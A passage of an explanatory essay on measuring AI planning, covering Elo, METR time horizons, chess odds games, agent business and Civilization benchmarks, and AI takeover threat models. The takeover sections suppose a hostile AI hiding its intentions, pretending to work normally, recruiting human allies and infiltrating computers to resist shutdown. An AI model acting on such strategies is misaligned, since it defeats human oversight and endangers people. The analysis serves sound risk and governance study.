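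Another candidate scale, based on work by John Wentworth, treats each extra unit of value as an extra bit. But units of value are arbitrary, so switching from pounds to pence would multiply the differences between planners by 100.

Altair sees less need for a repair. He defines optimisation as movement up a ranking, and argues that an agent needs to know how much better one result is than another only when it chooses between gambles. This definition is reasonable, but people who want to know what a better planner would gain still need to know how much better its results would be.

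### Planning, wealth and repeated attempts

Optimisation power also mixes the quality of a plan with the means to carry it out. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked what distinguishes it from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with the bits achieved in any one domain. A commenter on the later post imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but pressing the first scores far more bits. Similarly, a large manufacturer with shelf space in every supermarket could score more bits than the kettle company with the same plan.

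Another of Yudkowsky's readers complained that the measure doesn't account for the number of trials. Someone who could test a thousand random plans and keep the best would typically get a result worth about 10 bits without any planning skill. Yudkowsky thought nobody could calculate exact values for most real problems, and offered the measure as an ideal to compare practical methods with.

### Elo ratings

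Elo ratings need no default distribution, because they compare players with one another. The physicist Arpad Elo developed them for chess. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Two equally rated players each expect 0.5. With a lead of 400 points, the stronger player expects 1/(1 + 0.1) = 0.91, or about 91 points from 100 games. With a lead of 800, the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.01) = 0.99, or about 99 points. Each additional 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' scores by ten, from 10:1 to 100:1 and so on.

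After each game, a player's rating changes by a constant times the difference between the actual and expected scores. If the constant is 20, a player rated 400 points above their opponent gains about 2 points for a win and loses about 18 for a loss. Over many games, the ratings settle where the expected scores match the actual ones.

The formula can also estimate a rating difference from results. Ataraxos took 17 points from its 20 Stratego games against Niemeijer, which implies a rating lead of about 300. If two of its wins had been losses, the estimate would have been about 190. The Generals.io program beat Mithraaaa by 189 games to 67, which implies a lead of about 180, and turning two of its wins into losses would lower that estimate by only about 7.

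Large leads are especially hard to measure. A player who is 800 points behind should score about one point in 101 games, so the weaker player will usually score nothing in a 20-game match. The same would happen with a lead of 1,200, so the match usually couldn't distinguish the two leads. Rating systems address this by using players of intermediate strength. If A leads B by 400 points and B leads C by 400, the system predicts that A leads C by 800.

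That prediction can fail when one player's style is particularly effective against another's. The program that exploited KataGo's weakness won more than 97% of their games. That result by itself implies a lead of over 600 points, far more than the program's general standard of play would justify.

Elo ratings are also comparable only among players linked by games, either directly or through other opponents. Elo predicts results from the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating in a group would not change the predictions. A Go rating of 3,000 and a Stratego rating of 3,000 therefore need not represent equal skill. Chess players can measure how much material offsets a rating lead by having the stronger player start with fewer pieces, but the result applies only to chess. Business and politics rarely have the repeated contests with clear winners that a reliable rating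 needs. Even if they did, the rating would not distinguish a company with a better plan from one with more money.

### METR's task time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compares AI with people without having them compete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to complete tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The best systems' horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

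METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation gets these figures. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so a task that took one person one hour and another person four hours would count as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.

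An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and software can check automatically whether it succeeded. METR fits a curve to the results, which, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The formula has the same form as Elo's, with the length of the task in place of the opponent's rating.

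OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to METR's results as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These two points put b at about 0.8, and the curve then predicts success on about 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

The 50% chance describes tasks near the horizon as a group, and the chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

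The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons matters a lot for planning because the steps of a plan often depend on each other. If a plan requires three tasks and each has an independent 50% chance of success, the whole plan works one time in eight. At 80% per task, it works about half the time. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more short tasks with very few errors in them.

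### Why METR distrusts values above 16 hours

METR's 50% horizon for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The tasks used for the original trend ranged from one second to 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). If a system succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the results give little information about the task length at which its success rate would fall to half.

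The estimates were already imprecise below that limit. METR (2026), in a note on the measure's limitations, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A few long tasks can change an estimate substantially. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but had an estimated 50% horizon of only 59 minutes. The model failed every task in the two-to-four-hour range, which lowered the whole curve.

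Analysis choices affect the results more when few tasks are hard enough to challenge the models. In a later post, METR (2026) reports that correcting a curve-fitting mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models.

The human timings add further uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the timings as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so METR's trend is more dependable than the horizon of any one model. But ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might also affect the trend.

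Equal multiples on the scale don't represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks of about two to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

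METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models did worse where success required judgment. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Deciding what is worth testing is closer to setting a strategy than fixing a program is, so this result is a reason not to assume that long time horizons on software tasks carry over to planning in general.

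### A long task is not a long-range strategy

METR's time horizon measures an amount of work, not how far ahead a system plans. A programmer might spend 16 hours tracking down a fault and know within minutes whether the repair works. The owners of the kettle company might take only an hour to decide on a ten-year factory lease, but their planning horizon is much longer because they have to consider ten years of demand. Planning depth, the number of steps a planner looks ahead, differs from both, since a chess player can look several moves ahead in under a minute.

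The horizon is also not the length of time an AI system can work alone. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Long tasks provide some evidence about planning. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems and the agent must remember what it has tried. The agent may need to revise its plan repeatedly, but METR supplies the objective. Outside the test, a planner may also face a rival who responds to its moves or a retailer who needs persuading.

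The human baseline is also fairly weak. METR's professionals are skilled, but they come to each task with little background, like a new employee or a freelancer. Their times don't show how quickly someone who knew the project could finish, or what a well-run company could do.

Results on real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These figures imply a 50% horizon of roughly two hours in October. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

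*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates 80% horizons of about nine minutes for work inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, compared with about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's suite. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible tasks. Some of the gap comes from the human timings, because an expert who knows the field may work up to ten times faster than METR's professionals. Naam thinks the gap is too large for this to explain fully.

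### What the measures can show about AI and people

| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation power | How much rarer an AI system's result is than a human one, if both have the same default distribution and ranking of outcomes | How much more the result is worth, or whether it came from a better plan, greater resources or more attempts |
| Elo rating | How often an AI system should beat people in a particular kind of contest, given enough connected results | How good either side is in another domain, or how an opponent with an unusual strategy would do |
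| METR's task time horizon | How long skilled individuals need for the software tasks that an AI system completes at a stated success rate | How far ahead the system can plan, or whether it could out-plan a well-run organisation |

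## Can better planning make up for fewer resources?

An AI system that tried to overpower humanity would probably start with far fewer resources than people, who run the power stations, own the computers and command the armies. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity in such a fight to an amateur playing a chess grandmaster. He saw little point in discussing how the fight would go, because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent".

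The blogger titotal quotes this remark in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* and replies that an amateur can beat a grandmaster if the amateur has enough extra material. Players of unequal strength often make a game fair by giving odds, which means the stronger player removes one or more of their own pieces before the start.

### An amateur against Stockfish

titotal played the chess engine Stockfish 14 at several handicaps to find out how much extra material an amateur needs to beat it. Stockfish's rating was about 3549 and titotal's was about 1100, on a rough conversion from online ratings. With equal material, the Elo formula gives the weaker player about one chance in 1.3 million. Players usually count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, so each side normally starts with 39 points.

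| Stockfish plays without | Material at the start | titotal's results |
|---|---|---|
| A queen | 39 points against 30 | One loss in ten games (about 90% wins) |
| Two bishops | 39 against 33 | Two wins and two losses (about 50%) |
| A rook | 39 against 34 | First win after about 50 games (about 2%) |

The winning strategy was simply to avoid serious blunders and trade pieces at every opportunity. If both sides lose all their bishops and knights, a lead of 39 to 30 becomes 27 to 18, so the player with the extra queen goes from having 30% more material to 50% more. Trading also leaves Stockfish with fewer pieces to set traps with. An extra rook helped much less because rooks start in the corner and usually join the game late. By then, Stockfish had often won back most of the difference.

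By titotal's estimate, the extra queen let an 1100-rated player perform like one rated about 3900. The figure is rough because the samples are small, but skill alone seems unlikely to have produced nine wins in ten.

In chess, extra pieces are worth less to weaker players. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster whom titotal quotes, found when he was rated about 2400 that he could start without a knight and break even against a player rated 1800. He thought an 1100 player could do the same only against someone rated about 900, and that an extra knight would be worth perhaps 50 rating points to an average eight-year-old. As a child, titotal often lost to their father, a strong player who started without his queen.

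*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states a similar limit formally. Suppose a planner can choose from a set of plans Π₁, and extra resources enlarge it to Π₂, which still contains every plan in Π₁ at no added cost. The best expected result in Π₂ is then at least as good as the best in Π₁. But the planner may not find the better plan, or may carry it out badly. A human advantage in resources would therefore help less if governments were slow to recognise a threat or couldn't agree on how to respond.

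### Programs that specialise in odds games

Stockfish is a poor test of what a stronger planner can do with fewer resources, because it chooses moves as if its opponent will reply well. When it is a queen down, it rates almost every line as lost, so its ratings do little to favor positions that would confuse an amateur. A good human player would set traps, and for this reason even titotal suspected that a grandmaster might do better than Stockfish at these odds.

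Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, measured how much the assumption weakens play. A program using AlphaZero-style tree search played without its queen against a fixed opponent. It won 23% of games when it searched 100 positions per move and 35% when it searched 800, but only 25% when it searched 20,000. At 20,000, its style resembled that of an ordinary engine, which plays well from an equal start but badly from a losing position.

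Joshi's alternative limits how well the opponent plays in the program's search. Once the search has examined the opponent's replies a set number of times, it stops shifting towards the best ones and instead samples replies in the proportions it has tried them so far.

Suppose the program can play a quiet move worth −0.8 whatever the reply, on a scale where −1 is a certain loss. It can also set a trap, worth −0.9 if the opponent finds the one good answer and +0.5 otherwise. An ordinary search eventually finds the good answer and chooses the quiet move. If the imagined opponent's frozen proportions include the good answer only half the time, the trap is worth 0.5 × (−0.9) + 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.2, so the program sets it. With the proportions frozen, the program won 37% of games at 100 positions, 58% at 800 and 82% at 20,000. More search now helped because it no longer made the imagined opponent stronger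 too.

The best-known odds programs are versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* describes how volunteers first adjusted the engine's settings to suit weaker opponents, then achieved much stronger play by training networks for particular handicaps.

Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports an unofficial match in which a network tuned for odds games played without a knight against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Each side had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move, and Leela won 14 games, drew two and lost two. An earlier engine, Komodo Dragon, had won only three of its 21 knight-odds games against grandmasters, with eight draws and ten losses. Even the best players struggle against Leela in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes for the whole game. According to Kaufman, in *Hikaru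 completes trilogy with Leela*, Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest players in the world, lost a blitz match at knight odds by 14 to 2 and another at rook odds by 9½ to 4½. He drew a still faster match at queen odds.

### Rook odds with time to think

In November 2025, 19 players met at a club in Jerusalem to play the chess engine Leela at classical time limits, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move. They played for prize money, under conditions that ruled out cheating. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that in the 31 games Leela started without a rook, it won 18, drew eight and lost five.

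That is 18 + 8/2 = 22 points out of 31, or 71%. By the Elo formula, scoring 22 points to the opponents' 9 implies a rating lead of 400 × log10(22/9), or about 155 points. Its opponents' ratings averaged 2166, so Leela performed like a player rated 2166 + 155 = 2321, roughly the standard of a FIDE Master, two titles below grandmaster. It played at blitz speed, on up to 12 boards at once, from a home computer. Many of its opponents were teenagers who were probably better than their ratings, so Leela's true performance rating may be somewhat higher.

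The people who won had to play almost perfectly. Lichess, the website that hosted the games, gives each player an accuracy score based on Stockfish's analysis. Nobody beat Leela with a score below 97%, and some players lost with 90–92%. The winners traded pieces to reach endgames where their extra material was decisive, which is also how titotal beat Stockfish. Most losers made no obvious blunder, but they had to choose among so many complicated lines that they eventually overlooked something or ran short of time.

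Leela did much better when its human opponents had less time. In rook-odds blitz against grandmasters from the world's top 50, it won 39 games, drew 11 and lost nine. Its opponents had an average rating of 2714, and its results gave it a performance rating of 2909, almost 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. Kaufman says that moving from classical chess to blitz usually lowers people's quality of play by about 500 points, so thinking time seems to matter slightly more in odds games.

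People can also compete with a chess engine at smaller odds when they have time to think. In January 2025, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin led Leela 4 to 3 with one game left in a classical match at knight odds, according to *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025).

### The queen-for-knight challenge of 2026

In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could outscore Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela started without its queen and the opponent started without one knight. This gave the opponent 36 points of material to Leela's 30. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that, with three minutes per player, Leela took over 86% of the points in the first 300 games against strong players. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move.

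Grandmasters and International Masters, who hold the title just below grandmaster, played more than 400 games at the new time limit. Only Jeffery Xiong, who is rated above 2700 at blitz, won the prize. He won by 20 points to 14, despite a losing record on his first day. The next best player lost by 32 to 25. People took more than 70 moves on average to beat Leela, which often kept the position closed so that they couldn't easily use the queen.

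In the online discussion *Queen for Knight challenge*, the chess programmer Whittington (2026) objected that blitz proves little, since people make careless mistakes when they have only seconds per move. He wanted games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman agreed that Leela's rating would be several hundred points lower in long games, but said it was hard to persuade titled players to play them for small prizes, and that cheating was harder to detect in them. He added that people who lose at full queen odds have usually made a fairly obvious blunder.

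Whittington's objection is good if the question is how many pieces a perfect player could give up against careful opposition. But real-world planners often have to act before they have thought everything through, and an opponent who can force them to do so gains an advantage that doesn't show up in a count of resources.

The Leela results weaken titotal's argument but don't overturn it. Much of the apparent limit on superior planning in the Stockfish games arose because Stockfish chose moves as if its opponent would play better than it did. Better planning also helps more when a position is too complicated for people to work out. In noughts and crosses, anyone who knows the right replies can draw against any opponent, so intelligence beyond that level gives no advantage.

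Some handicaps still seem decisive. No planner, however good, could be expected to beat a competent amateur if it had only a king. When Leela played five classical games in Jerusalem without its two knights, it won one, drew three and lost one, for a performance rating of 1743. One draw followed a computer crash, and several opponents were young and probably underrated, but 1743 is still far below 2321.

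### Does the result carry over to real conflict?

Real conflicts have no agreed starting position. A chess program that is a queen down has to play from that position, but an AI system with few resources could put off a conflict until it had more. It could also hide its intentions, while both chess players can see the whole board. One reader responded to titotal by arguing that a hostile AI would not reveal itself when it was weakest, and that detecting deception is itself a contest of intelligence.

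Each side's resources are also less fixed outside chess. A planner that was good at persuasion could win over its opponents' supporters, such as officials and engineers. New technology could make existing weapons much less useful. Speed matters more too, because a chess program has to wait for its opponent to move, while a fast planner in a real conflict could act many times before people responded. Most of these differences favour the better planner, as titotal acknowledges.

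People also have advantages with no equivalent in chess. If they discovered a hostile AI early, they might face it with all the world's armed forces while it still depended on them for electricity and computers. They could then cut the power or, as titotal suggests, fire a missile at the server farm, and planning can't help an AI that has already lost its hardware. This could put the AI at a far greater disadvantage than starting a chess game without a queen.

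People would lose some of this advantage if they automated more of the economy. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that an AI system could more easily control factories, vehicles and power grids that run automatically than ones that need human workers. To control a power station that needs 200 staff, a hostile AI would have to replace them or get many of them to cooperate, but it might need only access to the software if the station were automated.

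A planner that starts with little would have to build up its resources in stages. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) models this with an AI system that wants to take resources from people of varying power. It can take from anyone weaker, but it must use resources to become more powerful. So it must first take enough from the weakest people to gain the power to take from stronger ones, and it can't start unless the first step requires no resources.

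The kettle company would face the same problem if it tried to overtake a dominant brand. It might win over one small shop, use the profit to supply a regional chain, and use the profit from that to supply a supermarket. But if the regional chain required more kettles than the profit from the first shop could pay for, the company couldn't expand beyond that shop.

A small advantage in planning might not be enough to get through these stages. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) argues that an agent slightly better at prediction and slightly faster to respond is not guaranteed to dominate other agents in the physical world, because it may still be unable to fend off their attacks. It would need overwhelming superiority to be sure of the advantage. But an agent that gained a large lead in resources by luck might turn it into permanent dominance before the others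 caught up. Someone who saw only the result could easily mistake that luck for better planning.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

All of this assumes that the AI system has superior skill and people have superior resources. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems might not need superior skill, because they could come to outnumber people. He sets aside why AI systems would want to overthrow humanity, and asks what would happen if systems with roughly human abilities worked together to do it.

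His argument starts from the fact that it takes far more computing power to train an AI system than to run it. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of work

which is about 300 million years. The developer could use it to run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is over 100 times as many workers as the US armed forces have, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. In principle, the developer could instead run 30 million copies at ten times the speed, if the hardware allowed it.

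The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and do research on how to run more copies on each computer, so Karnofsky thinks their numbers could reach billions. At that point people would no longer have their large advantage in resources. An AI population as large as humanity's, with similar skills and growing resources, would be a serious threat even if none of its members planned better than a capable person.

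The figures are illustrative. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes about a tenth of the computing power given by the central estimate in his source report. Using that central estimate and leaving his other figures unchanged would reduce 300 million copies to 30 million. He says that using the report's central estimates throughout would strengthen his argument, because they also assume more computing power for training. Output might not grow in proportion to the number of copies, since very large groups lose time to communication and duplicated effort. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* suggests that copies of one system might coordinate much better than groups of people do, but this has not been shown at such a scale.

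Karnofsky considers the objection that people could simply switch off the servers. He agrees that this would make things harder for the AI systems, but expects a large population of them to overcome the problem. They might recruit human allies to rent property and computers for them, or pretend to be working normally for the company that owned the servers. They could then develop weapons, or infiltrate enough of the world's computers to disable other people's equipment.

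Another objection is that many companies and governments would have AI systems, so no single one could take over. Karnofsky replies that this would help little if the AI systems sided with one another against people, because the outcome would then depend on how the total resources of AI systems compared with those of people. But if most AI systems stayed loyal to their owners, people could use them for defence and, under the strategy-stealing assumption, copy any strategy that worked for a hostile system. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but notes that civil wars and revolutions also have them and can still spread quickly once people see a chance of success.

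### How tests and permissions slow a planner

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, offers a formal reply to claims that a superintelligent system could take over within days or weeks. He represents an agent's impact as

IKC + KC + C

where I is its intelligence, K is its relevant knowledge and C is its control, meaning the actions it is able and permitted to take. Each runs from 0 to 1. An agent with I = 0.2, K = 0.5 and C = 0.1 has an impact of 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.16. Raising its intelligence to the maximum increases this only to 0.20, while raising its control to 0.5 instead increases it to 0.80.

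Luuk built this conclusion into the formula, which he calls schematic, by including C in every term. The formula also treats the three quantities as separate at a given moment, but an agent might use its intelligence to gain control, for instance by persuading an engineer to give it a password. Luuk covers this possibility in a separate account of how a takeover might unfold, where he asks how fast an agent can turn knowledge into control.

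He also models how much faster a more intelligent agent makes discoveries. Each agent picks ideas to test from a pool in which only a fraction r would lead to progress. With probability β, which represents intelligence, it identifies the best idea, and otherwise it picks at random. Its chance of picking a useful idea is therefore

β + (1 − β)r

Suppose one idea in ten is useful. An agent with β = 0.9 picks a useful one 91% of the time and an agent with β = 0.1 does so 19% of the time, so the first is about 4.8 times as fast. As useful ideas become rarer, this ratio rises towards 0.9/0.1 = 9 but never exceeds it.

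This limit depends on people's β, which nobody has measured, so it is less reassuring than it may sound. If their β were 0.0009, the limit would be 1,000. In Luuk's simulations, an agent with β = 0.9 was up to 82 times as fast as one with β = 0.0009.

The simulations give a stronger reason to expect delay, because choosing better tests doesn't make each test shorter. Even an agent that always chose the best available idea needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each test took one, although the two simulated problems also differed in other ways. Luuk's agents test one idea at a time. Karnofsky's millions of AI copies could run many tests at once if they had the laboratories, but they would still have to wait whenever one test depended on the result of another.

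Requiring human permission has a similar effect. Suppose an AI system can design a new motor in one day and a human team needs nine. If both then have to wait five days for a safety inspector, the AI system takes six days in total and the human team takes 14, so the AI system's advantage falls from ninefold to about 2.3-fold. In Luuk's simulation of purely digital work, such delays reduced the advantage of an agent with β = 0.9 over one with β = 0.1 from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold. He concludes that governments and companies should focus on restricting what AI systems can do and what secrets they can learn, and should require physical steps before important actions.

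Luuk's argument works best against a rapid takeover that needs new physical technology. He accepts that tests can be fast in purely digital domains, and that a system might not need to discover anything if a dangerous weapon already existed behind a single layer of authorisation. His argument is weaker against the slower route that Cold Takes describes, in which people use AI systems throughout the economy because it is profitable, and perhaps give them control of robots and weapons. In Luuk's terms, people would be raising C themselves. Permission requirements would still help, provided the people granting permission could recognise a harmful request and were willing to refuse it.

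## How well do AI systems plan in open-ended tasks?

An AI system that started with few resources would have to earn money, win allies and adjust its plans for months or years, which no chess program has to do. The closest tests so far use language-model agents. Software gives a language model a description of the situation, carries out the action it chooses, such as running a program or sending a message, and reports the result so the model can choose again. Researchers have put these agents in charge of simulated companies and civilisations, where the goal is distant, feedback comes late and much of the situation is hidden. Unlike AlphaZero, which practised on millions of games, these agents usually have to rely on general knowledge.

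### A software company for 500 days

Researchers at Princeton University built *CEO-Bench* (2026) to test whether an agent can run a business. The agent runs NovaMind, a made-up company that sells software subscriptions. According to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*, the company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the agent's score is the cash left after 500 simulated days. If the balance falls below zero, the company goes bankrupt and the run ends.

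The agent sets prices, buys advertising, pays for research and support, and negotiates with large clients. It can query a database of orders, payments and complaints, but it can't see how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay. Most spending reduces cash immediately, but the revenue it generates may arrive weeks later. Competitors raise customers' expectations, partly by copying the agent's improvements. Demand also rises and falls with a business cycle that the agent learns about only after a delay.

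A revised version of the paper, from July 2026, gives results for 16 models, with three runs each. These are some of them:

| | Cash at the end of the best run | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule-based program | $15.8 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 |
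| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $75,000 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 |
| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 |

Only three models ended their best run with more than $1 million. Ranking models by their best run also overstates how well inconsistent models would do in practice, because the owner of a real company would get only one run. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in one run but went bankrupt around day 190 in both of the others. Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 never went bankrupt, but they lost most of the starting money.

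The rule-based program, which uses no language model, beat every model. It keeps its prices fixed and sells to a single group of customers. Each day it spends $6,000 on improving the product for that group and, from day 20, $750 on advertising to them. It stops this spending if cash falls to $100,000. It also adjusts the company's computing capacity to match recent use. It does no market research and never negotiates.

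The program had two advantages over the models. First, the researchers tried 24 versions of it on the full 500 days, with the same random seed (the number that determines the simulation's chance events) as the models' runs, and reported the best. Second, the program advertises on the channel that works best for its customers, which it takes from the simulator's settings, whereas the models had to work this out from sales data. A simple strategy can therefore earn $15.8 million, but a newcomer might not find it at the first attempt. A much better strategy may also exist, since the researchers loosely estimate that a company could finish with about $2.2 billion.

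The scores changed a lot between versions of the paper. In the first version, as The Decoder reported in June, Claude Fable 5 made $47.15 million, Claude Opus 4.8 made $27.8 million and GPT-5.5 made $21.3 million. All three beat the rule-based program, whose score was the same as in July. The July figures replace these, but such a large revision is a reason to be cautious about the exact amounts. The July figures also predate the newest models.

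The better models did plan in recognisable ways. Claude Fable 5 kept revising its strategy until late in the run and wrote code to project the company's cash under several assumptions about how many customers would leave. Claude Opus 4.8 explored widely at first but became passive once it had built up some cash. Claude Opus 4.7 decided much earlier to spend less and wait. In the first four weeks, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 also forecast their cash much more accurately than three of the weakest models. *CEO-Bench* treats how often a model wrote "if" in its notes as a sign of contingency planning. This measure is crude, but Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 did use the word more often.

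When the researchers shortened the simulation to 50 days, none of the models they tested made a profit. They concluded that most models are also weak at coordinating decisions towards a short-term goal. They may be right, but a company that invests early will probably have less money for a while. Fable 5 had only about $626,000 left on day 30 of its best 500-day run. Without evidence that a good manager could make a profit in 50 days, we can't tell from the shorter test whether the models planned badly or their investments hadn't paid off yet.

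A second simulated startup gave broadly similar results. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models run a company for one simulated year, choosing contracts and managing employees while some clients acted in bad faith and the payroll grew. Each model played three times with different random seeds. Only three models consistently finished with more than the $200,000 they started with. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, averaging $1.27 million, and GLM-5 averaged $1.21 million at about one-eleventh of the running cost. One common mistake was taking on too many tasks at once.

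### A business-school exercise

The Princeton results include no human players, so they can't show whether a person would do better. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) avoids this problem by testing models on Back Bay Battery, a simulation that business schools already use. The player manages a company that earns about 80% of its revenue from an established type of battery and 20% from a new one, and divides the research budget between them over eight periods. Investing in the new technology reduces profit at first but may be essential later.

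Allen and McDonald ran the simulation hundreds of times with 34 models. They disguised the names in it so that models could not rely on anything they had read about the exercise. The score combined total profit, total revenue and revenue from the new technology at the end. They compared the models' results with past results from 249 MBA students at a leading American business school.

Models improved steadily at first. OpenAI's o3-mini got the highest score, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and all four beat the students' average. But models from later in 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored below both the students and the earlier models, even though they did better on most other tests. These later models earned high profits from the established battery but invested too little in the new one.

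This could be a failure to look ahead or a difference in objectives. A model that treated the task as maximising profit over eight periods might have planned well for that goal and still scored badly, because growth in the new technology also counts towards the score. Allen and McDonald say that the bias towards the established business explains only part of the decline, so there was probably another problem too.

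The human baseline is also modest. The average student is much easier to beat than the best one, and a real company would give the decision to experienced managers who could debate it. The exercise can show that some models plan about as well as a typical MBA student, but not that they would outperform a good management team.

Models seem to do better when they only have to write or judge a plan. Allen and McDonald describe earlier research in which evaluators rated business plans edited by GPT-3.5 higher than plans written by people, by 0.14 standard deviations. If both sets of ratings follow bell curves with the same spread, a random AI-edited plan would be rated higher than a random human one about 54% of the time. The advantage is slight, but GPT-3.5 is a very old model. Its ratings of startup strategies had a correlation of 0.52 with experts' ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match.

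### A civilisation that noticed France too late

In the *Civilization* computer games, each player builds an empire over hundreds of turns and can win in several ways, such as conquest, science, culture or diplomacy. Players have imperfect information about their rivals, and where a player founds a city may matter a hundred turns later.

*I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026) describes a game of *Civilization VI* in which an AI agent seemed to be winning. Its trade network dominated the map, it had allies on every border, and it was close to a diplomatic victory. But French culture had been spreading through every city for about a hundred turns. By the time the agent identified this as a threat, it had no peaceful way to stop it. On turn 305 it destroyed the city of Toulouse with two nuclear devices, but France still won.

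The agent may have had a good plan for winning by diplomacy, but it didn't have up-to-date information about what France was doing. The author, who builds AI for governments, had connected the agent to the game through 76 software tools, and the agent learned about a part of the game only when it used the right tool. A human player normally sees the map, army movements and a stream of notifications without asking for them. The author uses the term "sensorium effect" for the agent's failure to notice anything it doesn't check. In another game, the agent had tools for tracking religion and standing instructions to use them, but it built up a strong lead in science while France spread Catholicism across the map for 76 turns.

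These are individual games, which the author picked because they were interesting. *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence from 307 eight-player games of *Civilization V*. It tested seven language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. A model chose the overall strategy, such as which kind of victory to pursue and how aggressive to be, and the game's built-in AI moved the units.

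Because each long game has only one winner, Chen and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate every player's chance of winning on each turn. They used these estimates to give each strategist an Elo-style rating:

| Strategist | Rating |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, with briefings | 1503 |
| The game's built-in strategist | 1500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without briefings | 1497 |
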